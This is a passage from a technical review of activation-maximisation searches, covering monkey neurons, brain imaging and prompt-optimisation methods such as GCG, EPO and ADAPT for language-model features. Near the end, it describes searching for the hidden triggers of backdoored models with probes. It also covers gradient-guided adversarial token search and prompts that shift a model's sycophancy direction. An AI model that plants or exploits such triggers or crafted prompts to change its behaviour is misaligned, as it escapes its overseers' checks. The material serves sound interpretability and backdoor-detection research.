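Wang and Ponce tested 12 gradient-free methods with their default settings, on units from five layers in each of two networks, giving every search 3,000 evaluations. Four of the methods used covariance matrix adaptation (CMA). The others were two versions of differential evolution, three other evolutionary methods, a particle swarm, an automatic selector of algorithms, and random search. Bayesian optimisation was not among them, so the comparison does not show whether it would have done better or worse. The study used it only to tune the settings of a method that Wang and Ponce developed later. The rescaled Gaussian processes that work in thousands of dimensions were published two years after the study.

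Standard CMA did best, reaching on average 70% of the highest activation any method found for the same unit. A simplified form, DiagonalCMA, reached 68%. The next best method reached 35%, and random search 14%.

CMA draws its codes from a Gaussian cloud:

z = m + σu, with u ~ N(0, C).

The centre m is the algorithm's current best guess, the step size σ sets the width of the cloud, and the covariance matrix C sets its shape. After each generation, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best codes. It then adjusts σ and C to stretch the cloud along directions that have led to higher scores.

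Wang and Ponce compared CMA with the genetic algorithm, which was not one of the 12 methods, in a second benchmark on 70 units from seven layers of AlexNet. Averaged over all conditions, CMA's activations were 66% higher. The advantage was 96% without noise and fell to 52% with α = 0.2 and 46% with α = 0.5.

They then compared the genetic algorithm with CholeskyCMA, a faster version of CMA, on two monkeys with electrodes in early, middle and late visual areas. In each experiment they alternated between the two methods' pictures, so that any change in the recording would affect both equally. They excluded two of the 14 experiments because neither method raised the firing rate. In the other 12, CholeskyCMA's final generation reached 91% of CholeskyCMA's highest average firing rate, while the genetic algorithm's final generation reached 63% of that same rate. CholeskyCMA's result was therefore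 44% higher, close to CMA's advantage on networks with the most noise.

The comparison somewhat favoured CMA, because Wang and Ponce tuned two settings of CholeskyCMA but took the genetic algorithm's settings from Ponce and colleagues, who had not optimised them extensively. A longer search might also have reduced the gap. In an example from Xiao and Kreiman, the genetic algorithm was still improving after 3,000 presentations and levelled off at around 6,000. But recording time usually limits a live experiment, so performance after 3,000 presentations is the more useful measure.

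### Why CMA worked

The updates to CMA's covariance matrix C, which sets the shape of its cloud, were so small that C hardly changed, so a learned shape is unlikely to explain the result. With 4,096 dimensions, C has about 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 3,000 scores. The standard algorithm allows for this by scaling its updates to C in proportion to 1/d², where d is the number of dimensions.

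Wang and Ponce measured this with the condition number, the largest variance of the cloud in any direction divided by the smallest. It equals 1 for a perfect sphere. The table gives the final condition numbers and the average scores from the second benchmark. It includes two versions of SphereCMA, a method they built to test their explanation.

| Method | Condition number of C | Average score | Run time |
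|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | no covariance matrix | 0.333 | 16.6 s |
| Original CMA | 1.003 | 0.547 | 97.0 s |
| CholeskyCMA | 1.0002 | 0.556 | 42.4 s |
| DiagonalCMA | 1.12 | 0.563 | 6.6 s |
| SphereCMA, exponential decay | C fixed as a sphere | 0.596 | 25.4 s |
| SphereCMA, inverse decay | C fixed as a sphere | 0.546 | 25.9 s |

CholeskyCMA beat the genetic algorithm by a wide margin even though its cloud stayed almost perfectly round. DiagonalCMA, which adapts C faster, did better than the other CMA versions in the network's early layers but worse in the deeper ones. The overall difference was not significant.

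The shrinking step size explains more of CMA's success. The step size σ itself fell only from 3.0 to 2.3 and stopped falling after about 25 generations. But the codes' length (the square root of the sum of their squared numbers) grew, so the same step turned a code through a smaller angle. The typical angle between two codes of one generation fell from 90 degrees to 29. In this generator, a code's direction mainly determines what the picture shows, and its length mainly determines the contrast. The search therefore began with very different pictures and ended with small variations on one.

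Some directions in the space of codes change the picture a lot, but many barely change it. In the simulated searches, the codes moved furthest along the directions that changed the picture most. Among the 800 most influential directions, the correlation between influence (on a logarithmic scale) and distance travelled was 0.74. In 264 searches on monkeys it was 0.32, still higher than the roughly 0.2 in comparable searches that followed pure noise. A direction that doesn't alter the picture can't alter the response, so the search only drifts along it at random. In related work, Wang and Ponce found that removing directions with little or no effect on the picture could reduce the search to about 500 dimensions.

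SphereCMA provides a test of this explanation because it leaves out covariance adaptation. It keeps every code at the same length, searches equally in all directions around the current centre and reduces the angle of its steps on a fixed schedule. It scored 7% higher than CholeskyCMA when the angle decayed exponentially but lost that advantage with a different schedule, which is good evidence that the way steps shrink matters. The evidence about directions is weaker, because any search that selects pictures by their scores would tend to move along directions that affect the response, as the genetic algorithm presumably does too.

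SphereCMA was clearly the best method without noise, but with noise at α = 0.5 it did slightly worse than DiagonalCMA. Contrast may also explain part of its success. Wang and Ponce fixed the length of its codes at the value successful searches end with, so it began with high-contrast pictures, which usually activate visual neurons more.

### Following the gradients of a predictive model

Evolutionary algorithms work without a gradient, but researchers can also build a model of the neuron that has one. They record the neuron's responses to many stimuli and train a predictive model, ĥ, on this data. They then use backpropagation to change a stimulus x until s(ĥ(x)) is high, present it to the animal, and measure the real response. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes these steps as a test of whether the model has captured how pixels map to neural responses.

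Once trained, the model can evaluate millions of stimuli without further recording. Its training data can be reused for several targets, whereas an evolutionary search has to start again for each one. However, the gradient that guides the search comes from the model and may differ from the neuron's own. A search for the highest predicted response tends to select stimuli for which the model's prediction is too high, so only measuring the neuron's response to the chosen stimulus can show whether it works.

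Training usually takes too long to repeat after every stimulus, so most such experiments complete the loop only once, as Gaziv and colleagues did when they fitted their model overnight. In *Factorized Neural Processes for Neural Processes*, Cotton, Sinz and Tolias (2020) trained a network to infer a new neuron's preferences directly from a small set of its responses. For neurons in the mouse visual cortex, its predictions were about as accurate as those of conventionally fitted models and almost 100 times faster to obtain. A model this fast could be updated during the recording session.

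In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a predictive model to control neurons in macaque V4. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses their data, reports that they recorded from three monkeys viewing 640 grey pictures of objects on random backgrounds, and averaged the response to each picture over 31 to 51 presentations. They built a model of each recording site from the internal activity of AlexNet, then used these models to synthesise new patterns of pixels.

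These patterns pushed the real firing rates of the chosen sites above the levels that occur naturally. Bashivan and colleagues also used the method to control the activity of whole populations, though they call the results "not yet perfect". The pictures looked very different from those they had used to fit the model. A search for unusually strong responses is likely to produce such unfamiliar pictures, on which predictive models are usually least reliable.

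Edgar Walker and colleagues published a similar experiment on the mouse primary visual cortex in 2019, using recordings from thousands of neurons. They called the method an "inception loop" and the resulting pictures "most exciting inputs". Many of these pictures had more complex shapes than the simple striped patches that, according to the textbook account, neurons in this area respond to best. The synthesised pictures activated the neurons more than control pictures did when the researchers showed them to the same mice.

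Later work shows that such models can also predict which changes to a picture leave a neuron's response high. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) compares variations chosen with a model to random variations whose pixel values were closer to those of the most exciting picture. In live mice, the random variations evoked 55% as much activity as the chosen ones, so similarity to the most exciting picture cannot explain the model's success.

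Researchers can search for inputs to a differentiable model without using its gradients. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) used gradients to synthesise the most and least exciting pictures for models of macaque neurons, but also ran more than a million natural pictures through the models and ranked them. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) used Wang and Ponce's evolutionary software to search for pictures that would activate a model of the human amygdala. This search used the model's responses instead of responses measured from a person in a scanner.

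### Sentences that activate the language network

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to people reading sentences. They targeted the average fMRI activity of the language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to spoken and written language. Five volunteers read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict the average response to a sentence from its activations in one layer of GPT2-XL, a language model. For sentences left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38. Measurement noise limited the achievable correlation to about 0.56.

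They used the model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts, then selected the 250 with the highest predicted responses (the "drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest (the "suppress" sentences). One drive sentence was "Turin loves me not, nor will", and one suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch". Three new volunteers then read these sentences mixed with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the drive sentences produced an 85.7% higher response and the suppress sentences a 97.5% lower one. This is a demanding test because the model was built without data from the selected sentences or the new volunteers.

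In four other volunteers, the researchers grouped sentences of the same kind into blocks. The three kinds ranked in the same order by brain response, but the differences were much smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%. These percentages depend heavily on the baseline response. In the first experiment, the differences were only 0.27 and 0.29 standard deviations of the signal, which implies that the response to an ordinary sentence was only about 0.3 standard deviations. The model reliably found sentences that activate the language network more or less than usual, but no single percentage describes the size of the effect.

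Tuckute and colleagues also used the model's gradient to alter random sentences, then tested the results on two people. The sentences meant to activate the language network raised its response by 57%, but those meant to suppress the response failed to lower it. The altered sentences often resembled lists of words, and the model had been fitted only to sentences from real texts. Ranking existing sentences avoided this problem by keeping the search close to ordinary language.

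The extreme sentences also helped to show what the network responds to, because they included unusual wording that was rare among the original 1,000 sentences. Responses were generally stronger when a sentence was surprising, ungrammatical or implausible. Among the original sentences, the correlation between a sentence's log probability and the response it evoked was −0.30.

### Images guided by EEG

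In *MindPilot* (2026), Li, Xie and colleagues used EEG to guide an image search. In most of their tests, a predictive model replaced the person. The model takes an image and predicts the EEG signal at 17 electrodes over 250 time points. Its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.33 with real EEG, and the lower estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise was 0.39. Each image was scored by the cosine similarity between features of its EEG response and features of the target, which was the EEG response to another image.

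MindPilot's search treats both the predictive model and the brain as black boxes. It describes each picture by a list of numbers from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The predictive model produces the scores, and a Gaussian process serves as a separate surrogate for them. The algorithm follows the gradient of the surrogate's prediction to change the numbers. It also combines the lists of high-scoring pictures, as a genetic algorithm would, and passes the results to an image generator.

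In simulations based on models of ten people, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.74 after the first step and 0.85 at the best step. The last figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the best of several steps will score higher than a typical one even if the search has stopped making progress. None of these scores came from new recordings.

Li and colleagues also tested ten people with live EEG. The participants memorised a target picture for a minute, then viewed a series of pictures for five seconds each while their EEG responses guided the search. Their ratings of how similar the pictures were to the target rose over ten steps. These ratings correlated with the EEG scores, but only after the researchers excluded four participants for poor recordings, and they documented no numerical threshold for exclusion. Comparing these searches with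 ones guided by shuffled EEG would show how much of the improvement came from the brain signal.

A separate experiment used participants' own ratings instead of EEG to guide the search. The average rating of how positive the pictures made people feel rose from 0.45 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. This result supports the search algorithm, but not the claim that EEG can guide it.

### The cost of obtaining a gradient

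A predictive model lets researchers estimate a brain's response to any input and the gradient of that response, both of which they can calculate directly for an artificial network they have access to. Building such a model takes a lot of data. Tuckute and colleagues needed ten scanning sessions to fit theirs, and the V4 recordings required at least 19,800 presentations. The resulting gradient is still only an approximation. In a comparison by Ponce and colleagues, evolved pictures could activate neurons more than pictures optimised on network models of those neurons, even though the genetic algorithm had no gradient.

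With an artificial network, a researcher can skip the recording and fitting. Xiao and Kreiman, and later Wang and Ponce, tested their algorithms on network units without using the gradient, so that the units would resemble neurons. Their results show which gradient-free methods work well, but someone studying the network itself has no reason to avoid the gradient unless it is unavailable or misleading.

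## Gradient-guided search for inputs that activate a chosen feature in a neural network

Researchers who study networks for their own sake usually follow the gradient. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, avoided it so that their method could also work on real neurons. With images, following the gradient easily produces high activations, but it is hard to get pictures that people can recognise. With text, even a high activation can be hard to reach, because a prompt cannot change in small steps.

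### Images and the need for a prior

Erhan, Bengio and others introduced activation maximisation by gradient in 2009. Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and followed the gradient, with no other constraint, to maximise the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier. The network classified the resulting image as a bell pepper, but it looked like noise to a person.

The network's design is partly responsible. Many image networks shrink the image between layers by moving in steps of several pixels or by pooling neighbouring values. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains that backpropagation through such a layer gives some pixels larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, but it doesn't present this as a full explanation. The score also doesn't reward staying close to ordinary pictures.

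Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x), which is larger for less natural images:

x⋆ = arg max [s(h(x)) − R(x)].

One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It penalises a fine checkerboard much more than a smooth patch, but it does the same to a genuine edge. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the feature after the change. Olah and colleagues also describe gradient ascent using waves of different widths as coordinates instead of single pixels. This changes the direction of steepest ascent but not the location of the maxima.

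These methods mostly correct small-scale noise. The "bell pepper" image may still contain several pieces of pepper scattered around the frame. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned only local details, such as shiny green skin, or that adding more details may be easier than assembling a whole pepper when a search changes pixels one by one.

Searching an image generator's codes produces more coherent pictures than searching pixels directly. Ponce and colleagues did this for monkey neurons. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of generator to study networks, where backpropagation can continue through the generator to the code. They penalised the code instead of the image. Olah and colleagues caution that with such a strong prior, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the generator.

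Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this trade-off in terms of probability. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level, the one closest to p (as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(h(x))) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and a higher required activation means a larger β. With β = 2, an image whose activation is 3 units higher gets e⁶, or about 400, times as much extra weight. With β = 0, the result is ordinary natural images, and a very large β leads back to unconstrained maximisation. Taking logarithms shows the connection with the penalty. The most probable image under q maximises log p(x) + β s(h(x)), which is the same as subtracting the penalty R(x) = −log p(x)/β from the score.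 Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator that works by gradually removing noise, to draw many images from q instead of finding only its peak.

Other recent methods also use real or generated images to keep the search close to natural images. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts the picture until the distribution of its activations in earlier layers matches that of real reference images. For features inside image generators, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) starts from a picture generated with the feature artificially strengthened, then applies gradient ascent.

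### Estimating the effect of a token swap

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. Researchers can use gradients to adjust the embeddings so that they activate a chosen feature more strongly, then replace each one with the nearest real token's embedding. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) note in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that the resulting tokens can produce low activations. This can happen when the search ends far from any real token's embedding.

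The methods that work keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient to estimate what a swap would do. Suppose the prompt has token a at position i, with embedding e_a, and gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding. Replacing a with token b changes the score by approximately

gᵢ · (e_b − e_a).

One backward pass gives gᵢ for every position. Multiplying these gradients by the table of embeddings gives an estimate for every possible swap. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 320,000 estimates, whereas testing each swap would take 320,000 runs of the model. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how much each token in a response contributes to the rating a reward model gives that response.

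The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at its current slope, so its estimate can be wrong when the new token's embedding is far from the current one. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, the current token was at 0 and the score was x − x². The slope at 0 is 1. For a token at 0.2, the estimated gain is 0.2, close to the true gain of 0.16. For a token at 3, the estimated gain is 3, but the score falls by 6. A search that picked the token with the highest estimated gain would choose the one at 3.

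### Gradient-guided swaps and beam search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) deals with bad estimates by using the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It starts from an arbitrary prompt and ranks possible replacements by their estimated effect. It then randomly samples candidates from the top-ranked tokens, runs each changed prompt through the model, and keeps the one with the highest measured activation. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) used 32 candidates per round from a shortlist of 512 tokens, for 50 rounds. Nothing requires the tokens to make sense together, so the final prompt is usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and word fragments.

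Beam search does not use gradients. It starts with short prompts, makes several longer versions of each by adding a likely next token from the language model, and keeps only the versions with the highest activations. BEAST, the version that Cardoso and colleagues tested, kept 128 prompts and tried 32 continuations of each until the prompts were ten tokens long. Each step takes little compute because the same run of the model that scores a prompt also gives the probabilities for its next token.

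Adding tokens only at the end causes a problem when the score is the activation at the last position. Each new token becomes the one measured, so if a feature responds only to one particular word, the search may just repeat that word. A better prompt might need different context before the word, but this kind of search cannot change earlier tokens.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to find prompts that are both strongly activating and reasonably fluent. For a prompt t of n tokens, the algorithm maximises

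L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t≤i), tᵢ₊₁).

f(t) is the feature's activation, and m(t≤i) is the language model's prediction after the first i tokens. H is the cross-entropy, which for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The second term is λ times the average cross-entropy, so it is larger when the tokens are harder to predict. Random 12-token passages from the model's training text had an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with an average cross-entropy below 6 as ordinary enough.

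The weight λ sets how much fluency counts towards L. One of their searches, for a neuron in layer 2 of the language model Pythia-12B, returned the three prompts below, among others. The last three columns give L for three values of λ.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" | −0.05 | 3.75 | −0.42 | −3.80 | **−37.5** |
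| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.08 | **−1.60** | −58.4 |
| "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 6.71 | 11.96 | **5.51** | −5.25 | −112.9 |

The search selects gibberish that activates the neuron strongly if λ is small, and a readable phrase that doesn't activate it at all if λ is large. The right value depends on the feature and isn't known in advance, so EPO keeps eight prompts at once and scores each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10.

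In every round, the algorithm computes a gradient for each of the eight prompts and makes 32 variants of each by swapping one token for another from the shortlist. It then selects the best of all 256 variants for each λ. The same variant can be selected for several values of λ, and forbidding this made the results much worse. Every 30 rounds, the algorithm picks a λ at random, keeps only the prompt that is best for it and rebuilds the other seven from that one. This temporarily worsens the population, but within about ten rounds the prompts are usually better than before. A search of 300 rounds tests 76,800 variants and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

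EPO's objective has the same form as the one for images. The sum of the cross-entropies is −log p(t), where p(t) is the probability that the language model gives to the whole prompt, so maximising L is the same as maximising log p(t) + (n/λ) f(t). This is the formula of Zhou and colleagues with β = n/λ. For 12 tokens and λ = 1, β is 12. EPO searches for the peak of this distribution rather than sampling from it. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, similarly warn against using EPO to produce large sets of representative text.

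Results vary a lot between runs. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", changing only the random starting prompts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6, so a single run could miss the neuron's main pattern entirely. The successful runs also found rare triggers, including the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if", that would rarely appear in ordinary text.

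They also compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of text, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values than the scan when any prompt was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when prompts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6. EPO's advantage in this test therefore came from unusual text. Random directions may be a harsh test, though, because there is no particular reason to expect the network to represent anything along them.

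Some of the failures occur because the search changes only one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only the first leaves a broken word, which is less fluent and may not activate the feature any better. The search would have to accept this worse prompt before it could replace the second token. Thompson and colleagues suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens, and later versions of EPO do so.

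### Applying EPO to sparse autoencoder features

Shabalin and colleagues used EPO on features from sparse autoencoders in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. They scored each prompt by the dot product of the model's activations with the feature's direction, without the autoencoder's threshold, so the search had a gradient to follow even when the feature was off. The search took about five minutes per feature. The resulting prompts mostly resembled the corpus text that activated the same features, and some of those for GPT-2 produced higher activations than anything in about three million tokens.

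They also found that the fluency term, which rewards probable tokens, could fill the beginnings of prompts with odd word fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because the model gave these fragments high probability at the very start of a text. Placing the model's usual chat opening before each prompt solved the problem. A prompt with low cross-entropy is predictable to a particular model, and people usually, but not always, find such prompts readable.

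Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, applied EPO to directions associated with traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Each direction was the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the trait. They searched for eight-token prompts that moved the model's activations in the opposite direction, and tested each candidate with a changing set of questions so that it would work in more than one context. The most effective prompts were often fragmentary or multilingual. Starting the search from a short natural phrase instead of random tokens produced more fluent prompts that were almost as strong.

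### Changing several tokens together

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for finding fluent text that activates a chosen feature. It contains 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, selected to differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether activation falls on one token or extends over a whole passage.

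They also extended EPO with two ways of making larger changes to the prompts. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o receives the current prompts every 50 rounds and writes new ones that follow the same pattern. EPO-Inpainting uses a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 rounds, the method keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the others, and the model rewrites the rest. EPO then continues from the new text and can discard a poor rewrite.

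The main comparison counts only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO-Inpainting achieved a higher activation than the strongest corpus examples on 96.9% of features. It beat GPT-4o on 98.6%, although GPT-4o was given those corpus examples and an automatically written description of the feature. These figures match an appendix that covers only the 102 features from Gemma. The GPT-4o comparison covers even fewer, because GPT-4o produced a text within the cross-entropy range for only 75 of them.

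Most of this advantage came from the original EPO, which already beat the corpus examples on about 95% of features. EPO-Inpainting improved moderately on the original, beating it on 60% of features and losing on 37%. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO-Assist on 56% of features, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 66%, so the benchmark does not clearly show which of the two new methods is better.

Graham and colleagues also report activations as multiples of the strongest corpus example, with averages of 3.8 for EPO-Inpainting and 3.1 for EPO. These multiples are less trustworthy than the win rates. Corpus examples should never exceed 1 on this scale, but one reached 35, which suggests that the reference value was wrong for some features. A wrong reference value affects all methods equally on a given feature, so it shouldn't change which one wins.

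Some of the prompts gave a more accurate picture of a feature than the corpus had. One feature appeared from the corpus to respond to recent celebrities, but EPO found stronger activations with famous people from the past. Another responded mostly to the number "1", but its description was misleading, and GPT-4o failed to activate it strongly by following that description.

### Why two benchmarks rank the methods differently

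Cardoso and colleagues developed ADAPT to combine the strengths of beam search and gradient-guided swaps. It first runs several separate beam searches to produce promising prompts, and these searches can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt to improve the earlier context. The main search then swaps single tokens, drawing replacements from a gradient-based shortlist in about half of the rounds and from the model's own predictions in the rest. ADAPT keeps its prompts in three groups and reserves some places so that the groups do not compete for them, which prevents variants of one early success from displacing the others. It applies a fluency penalty mostly in later rounds.

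The experiments compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and beam search on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, with each run taking about 80 seconds. ADAPT found a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, than EPO on 78.6% and than beam search on 84.0%. GCG did better than beam search in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, so combining them made ADAPT's results more even across the network.

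In this comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features. Graham and colleagues had found EPO ahead of GCG on 92.4%. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the comparisons differ in several ways:

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma features compared | up to 102, from layer 15 upwards | 486, from six layers between 3 and 25 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens, or 8 to 15 for EPO |
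| Prompts that count | cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | all |
| GCG | one prompt per run | best of six independent prompts |
| EPO | population of eight | population of six |

The fluency filter is an obvious cause. Nothing in GCG keeps its prompts within the permitted range, and for 22 of the 102 features it produced no prompt that counted. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activation, which does not put GCG at this disadvantage. But the filter cannot explain everything, because EPO also had a higher average activation across all the unfiltered prompts in ContextBench (3.3 against 2.2).

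The number of independent searches probably matters too. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as EPO with a population of one, which gave EPO more prompts in each run. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six prompts. GCG improved its six separately, while EPO's six soon became small variations on one prompt at different levels of fluency. Because local maxima are so common, six separate searches are more likely to include a good one.

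Changing the score can also reverse the ranking of methods. When Graham and colleagues maximised a feature's average activation over the whole text instead of its highest activation on one token, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features, even with the fluency filter. EPO and its extensions are better for producing readable text, while ADAPT is the better-supported choice for finding the short prompt that activates a feature most strongly. Neither study compares ADAPT directly with EPO-Inpainting.

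### Whether fluency helps the search

Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG and found that larger penalty weights lowered activations across the whole set of 50 mostly difficult features. They tried weights from 0.3 to 9 to test whether the penalty, besides making prompts readable, could lead to higher activations by keeping the search away from local maxima in gibberish.

They also asked three raters, one of them an author, to rate from 1 to 5 how clearly each prompt showed the feature's pattern. The raters saw prompts for 60 features in random order, along with corpus examples and the authors' explanations. GCG with a penalty of λ = 1 scored no better than plain GCG. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations were generally easier to interpret (r = 0.645), and those with higher activations than the best corpus example were mostly clear, though they read as gibberish.

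ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than those of either version of GCG. This supports the method as a whole, but ADAPT also includes a fluency penalty that grows during the search. The experiment is therefore evidence against applying a constant penalty from the start, but it does not show whether a penalty applied late is useful. The prompts were also ten tokens long, so a reader could find the relevant word without much help from the grammar.

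### How reliable the gradient is

Every method based on the shortlist assumes that the estimated effect of a swap resembles the real one. Cardoso and colleagues checked this on 50 features. They took prompts from successive stages of earlier GCG searches and tested two sets of 64 swaps on each prompt. One set came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates, and the other from tokens to which the language model assigned high probability.

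In the shortlist of token swaps ranked by gradient, a swap near the bottom was nearly as likely to raise the activation as one near the top. The highest-ranked swaps still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because they occasionally included an exceptionally good one.

Among tokens drawn at random from the entire vocabulary, those with better gradient estimates more often produced an improvement. The gradient therefore helps to narrow the vocabulary to a shortlist, even though it is poor at ordering the tokens within it. GCG uses the gradient this way, drawing candidates at random from the shortlist and measuring each one.

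The gradient estimates had a more systematic error among the tokens proposed by the language model. Many of the helpful tokens were ranked near the top by the gradient, as expected, but a second cluster of them, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom. A search that relied only on the gradient would never try these, which is a good reason for ADAPT to take some of its swaps from the model's predictions.

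Results could still vary between searches even if the shortlist were perfect. In another test on 50 mostly difficult features, Cardoso and colleagues started three GCG searches from a prompt the model had written and three from random tokens. Searches from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the strongest corpus example's activation. The model-written prompt led to the better result in 62% of comparisons. The researchers tested only one prompt of each kind, selected because it had done best or worst in the main benchmark, so the size of this advantage may not generalise. The variation between searches from the same prompt is firmer evidence that one search per feature is not enough.

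### Searching for two features at once

A search can also target a combination of features, which may be too rare for a corpus to contain. Adding the two activations is a poor score because one strong feature can make up for the absence of the other. Shabalin and colleagues therefore used a different combination, which Cardoso and colleagues later adopted:

s = (f₁^0.1 + f₂^0.1)^10.

The activation pairs (5, 5), (9, 1) and (10, 0) each sum to 10, but under this formula they score 5,120, about 3,260 and 10. Raising either activation can still increase the score, but raising the weaker one increases it more.

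Shabalin and colleagues tried to activate a feature for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman on the same token. They couldn't do it by hand in a few minutes, and their best attempt ended in "Wonder-weed", where each half activated a different feature. EPO activated both strongly on one token, but only after they had reduced the fluency penalty to almost nothing, and neither feature reached its usual maximum.

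Cardoso and colleagues had similar difficulties with some pairs of features. If two features each respond to a different single word, there may be no token that activates both. Pairs worked better when one feature responded to a particular word and the other to a broad topic, such as "bit" and Marvel films. For Marvel films and magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Stark is the surname of a Marvel character). Cardoso and colleagues present these only as examples, so it is unknown how often such searches succeed.

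### Patterns that give no partial signal

All these searches depend on small improvements. If a prompt with one correct token scores slightly higher than a prompt with none, the search can keep that token and look for the next. Graham and colleagues also tested a case where this fails, using models that they or others had trained to behave differently whenever a hidden trigger was present. The search used only the probability of the changed behaviour as its score. It sometimes recovered a one-token trigger, but never one of two or three tokens.

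The output may not change at all until every token of such a trigger is in place. In that case, the response surface is flat except at one combination, and neither the gradient nor the measured scores show when a prompt is partly correct. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion possible two-token sequences and 33 trillion three-token sequences, so more rounds of single-token swaps would barely improve the chance of finding the trigger.

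Scoring only the output has another weakness. Graham and colleagues used the methods to rewrite one sentence of a story so that a chosen word became a likely continuation. In 8 of the 20 stories they inspected, EPO put the word itself into the sentence, which raised the score but revealed little about how the model uses context.

A target inside the network can provide a more gradual signal. Graham and colleagues studied a model whose hidden behaviour was triggered by a kind of situation rather than a fixed phrase. EPO had failed on this model when it used the output as its score. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that finds a direction in activation space separating examples with the trigger from examples without it. When EPO used this direction as its target, it found inputs much closer to the real trigger, and these produced the hidden behaviour almost every time. But training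 the probe required examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

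## Which conditions for Bayesian optimisation hold in a neural network

Neuroscientists use Bayesian optimisation because of the conditions they work under. The argument for using it on neural networks assumes that the same conditions hold there. It has six premises:

1. Each evaluation is expensive.
2. The readings are noisy, and they drift.
3. No gradient is available.
4. The space of inputs is small, and the response surface over it is smooth.
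5. Researchers can observe only part of the system.
6. They can produce the target state only by choosing an input.

When all six conditions hold, an experimenter needs a method that learns from a few noisy scores, as Bayesian optimisation does. If evaluations take little time or compute and a gradient is available, Bayesian optimisation may still work, but simpler methods will probably do better. If the space is too large or the surface too jagged, the surrogate predicts badly and the search can fail.

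### What one evaluation costs

The table compares the film experiment of Lorenz and colleagues, monkey experiments with generated pictures, Wang and Ponce's tests on network units, and the prompt searches of Thompson and colleagues.

| System | Time per evaluation | Time for 3,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Person in an fMRI scanner | 20 s | 16.7 hours |
| Monkey looking at pictures | about 0.8 s | about 40 minutes |
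| Unit in an image network | 2 to 32 ms | 7 to 97 s |
| Neuron in a language model | 2.6 ms | 8 s |

An evaluation of the language model is almost 8,000 times as fast as one in the scanner. The network times include the optimiser's own calculations, which explain most of the range for the image network, where searches took from 7 to 97 seconds. Every optimiser in that test had the same number of evaluations, so at least 90 seconds of the slowest search must have gone to something other than running the network.

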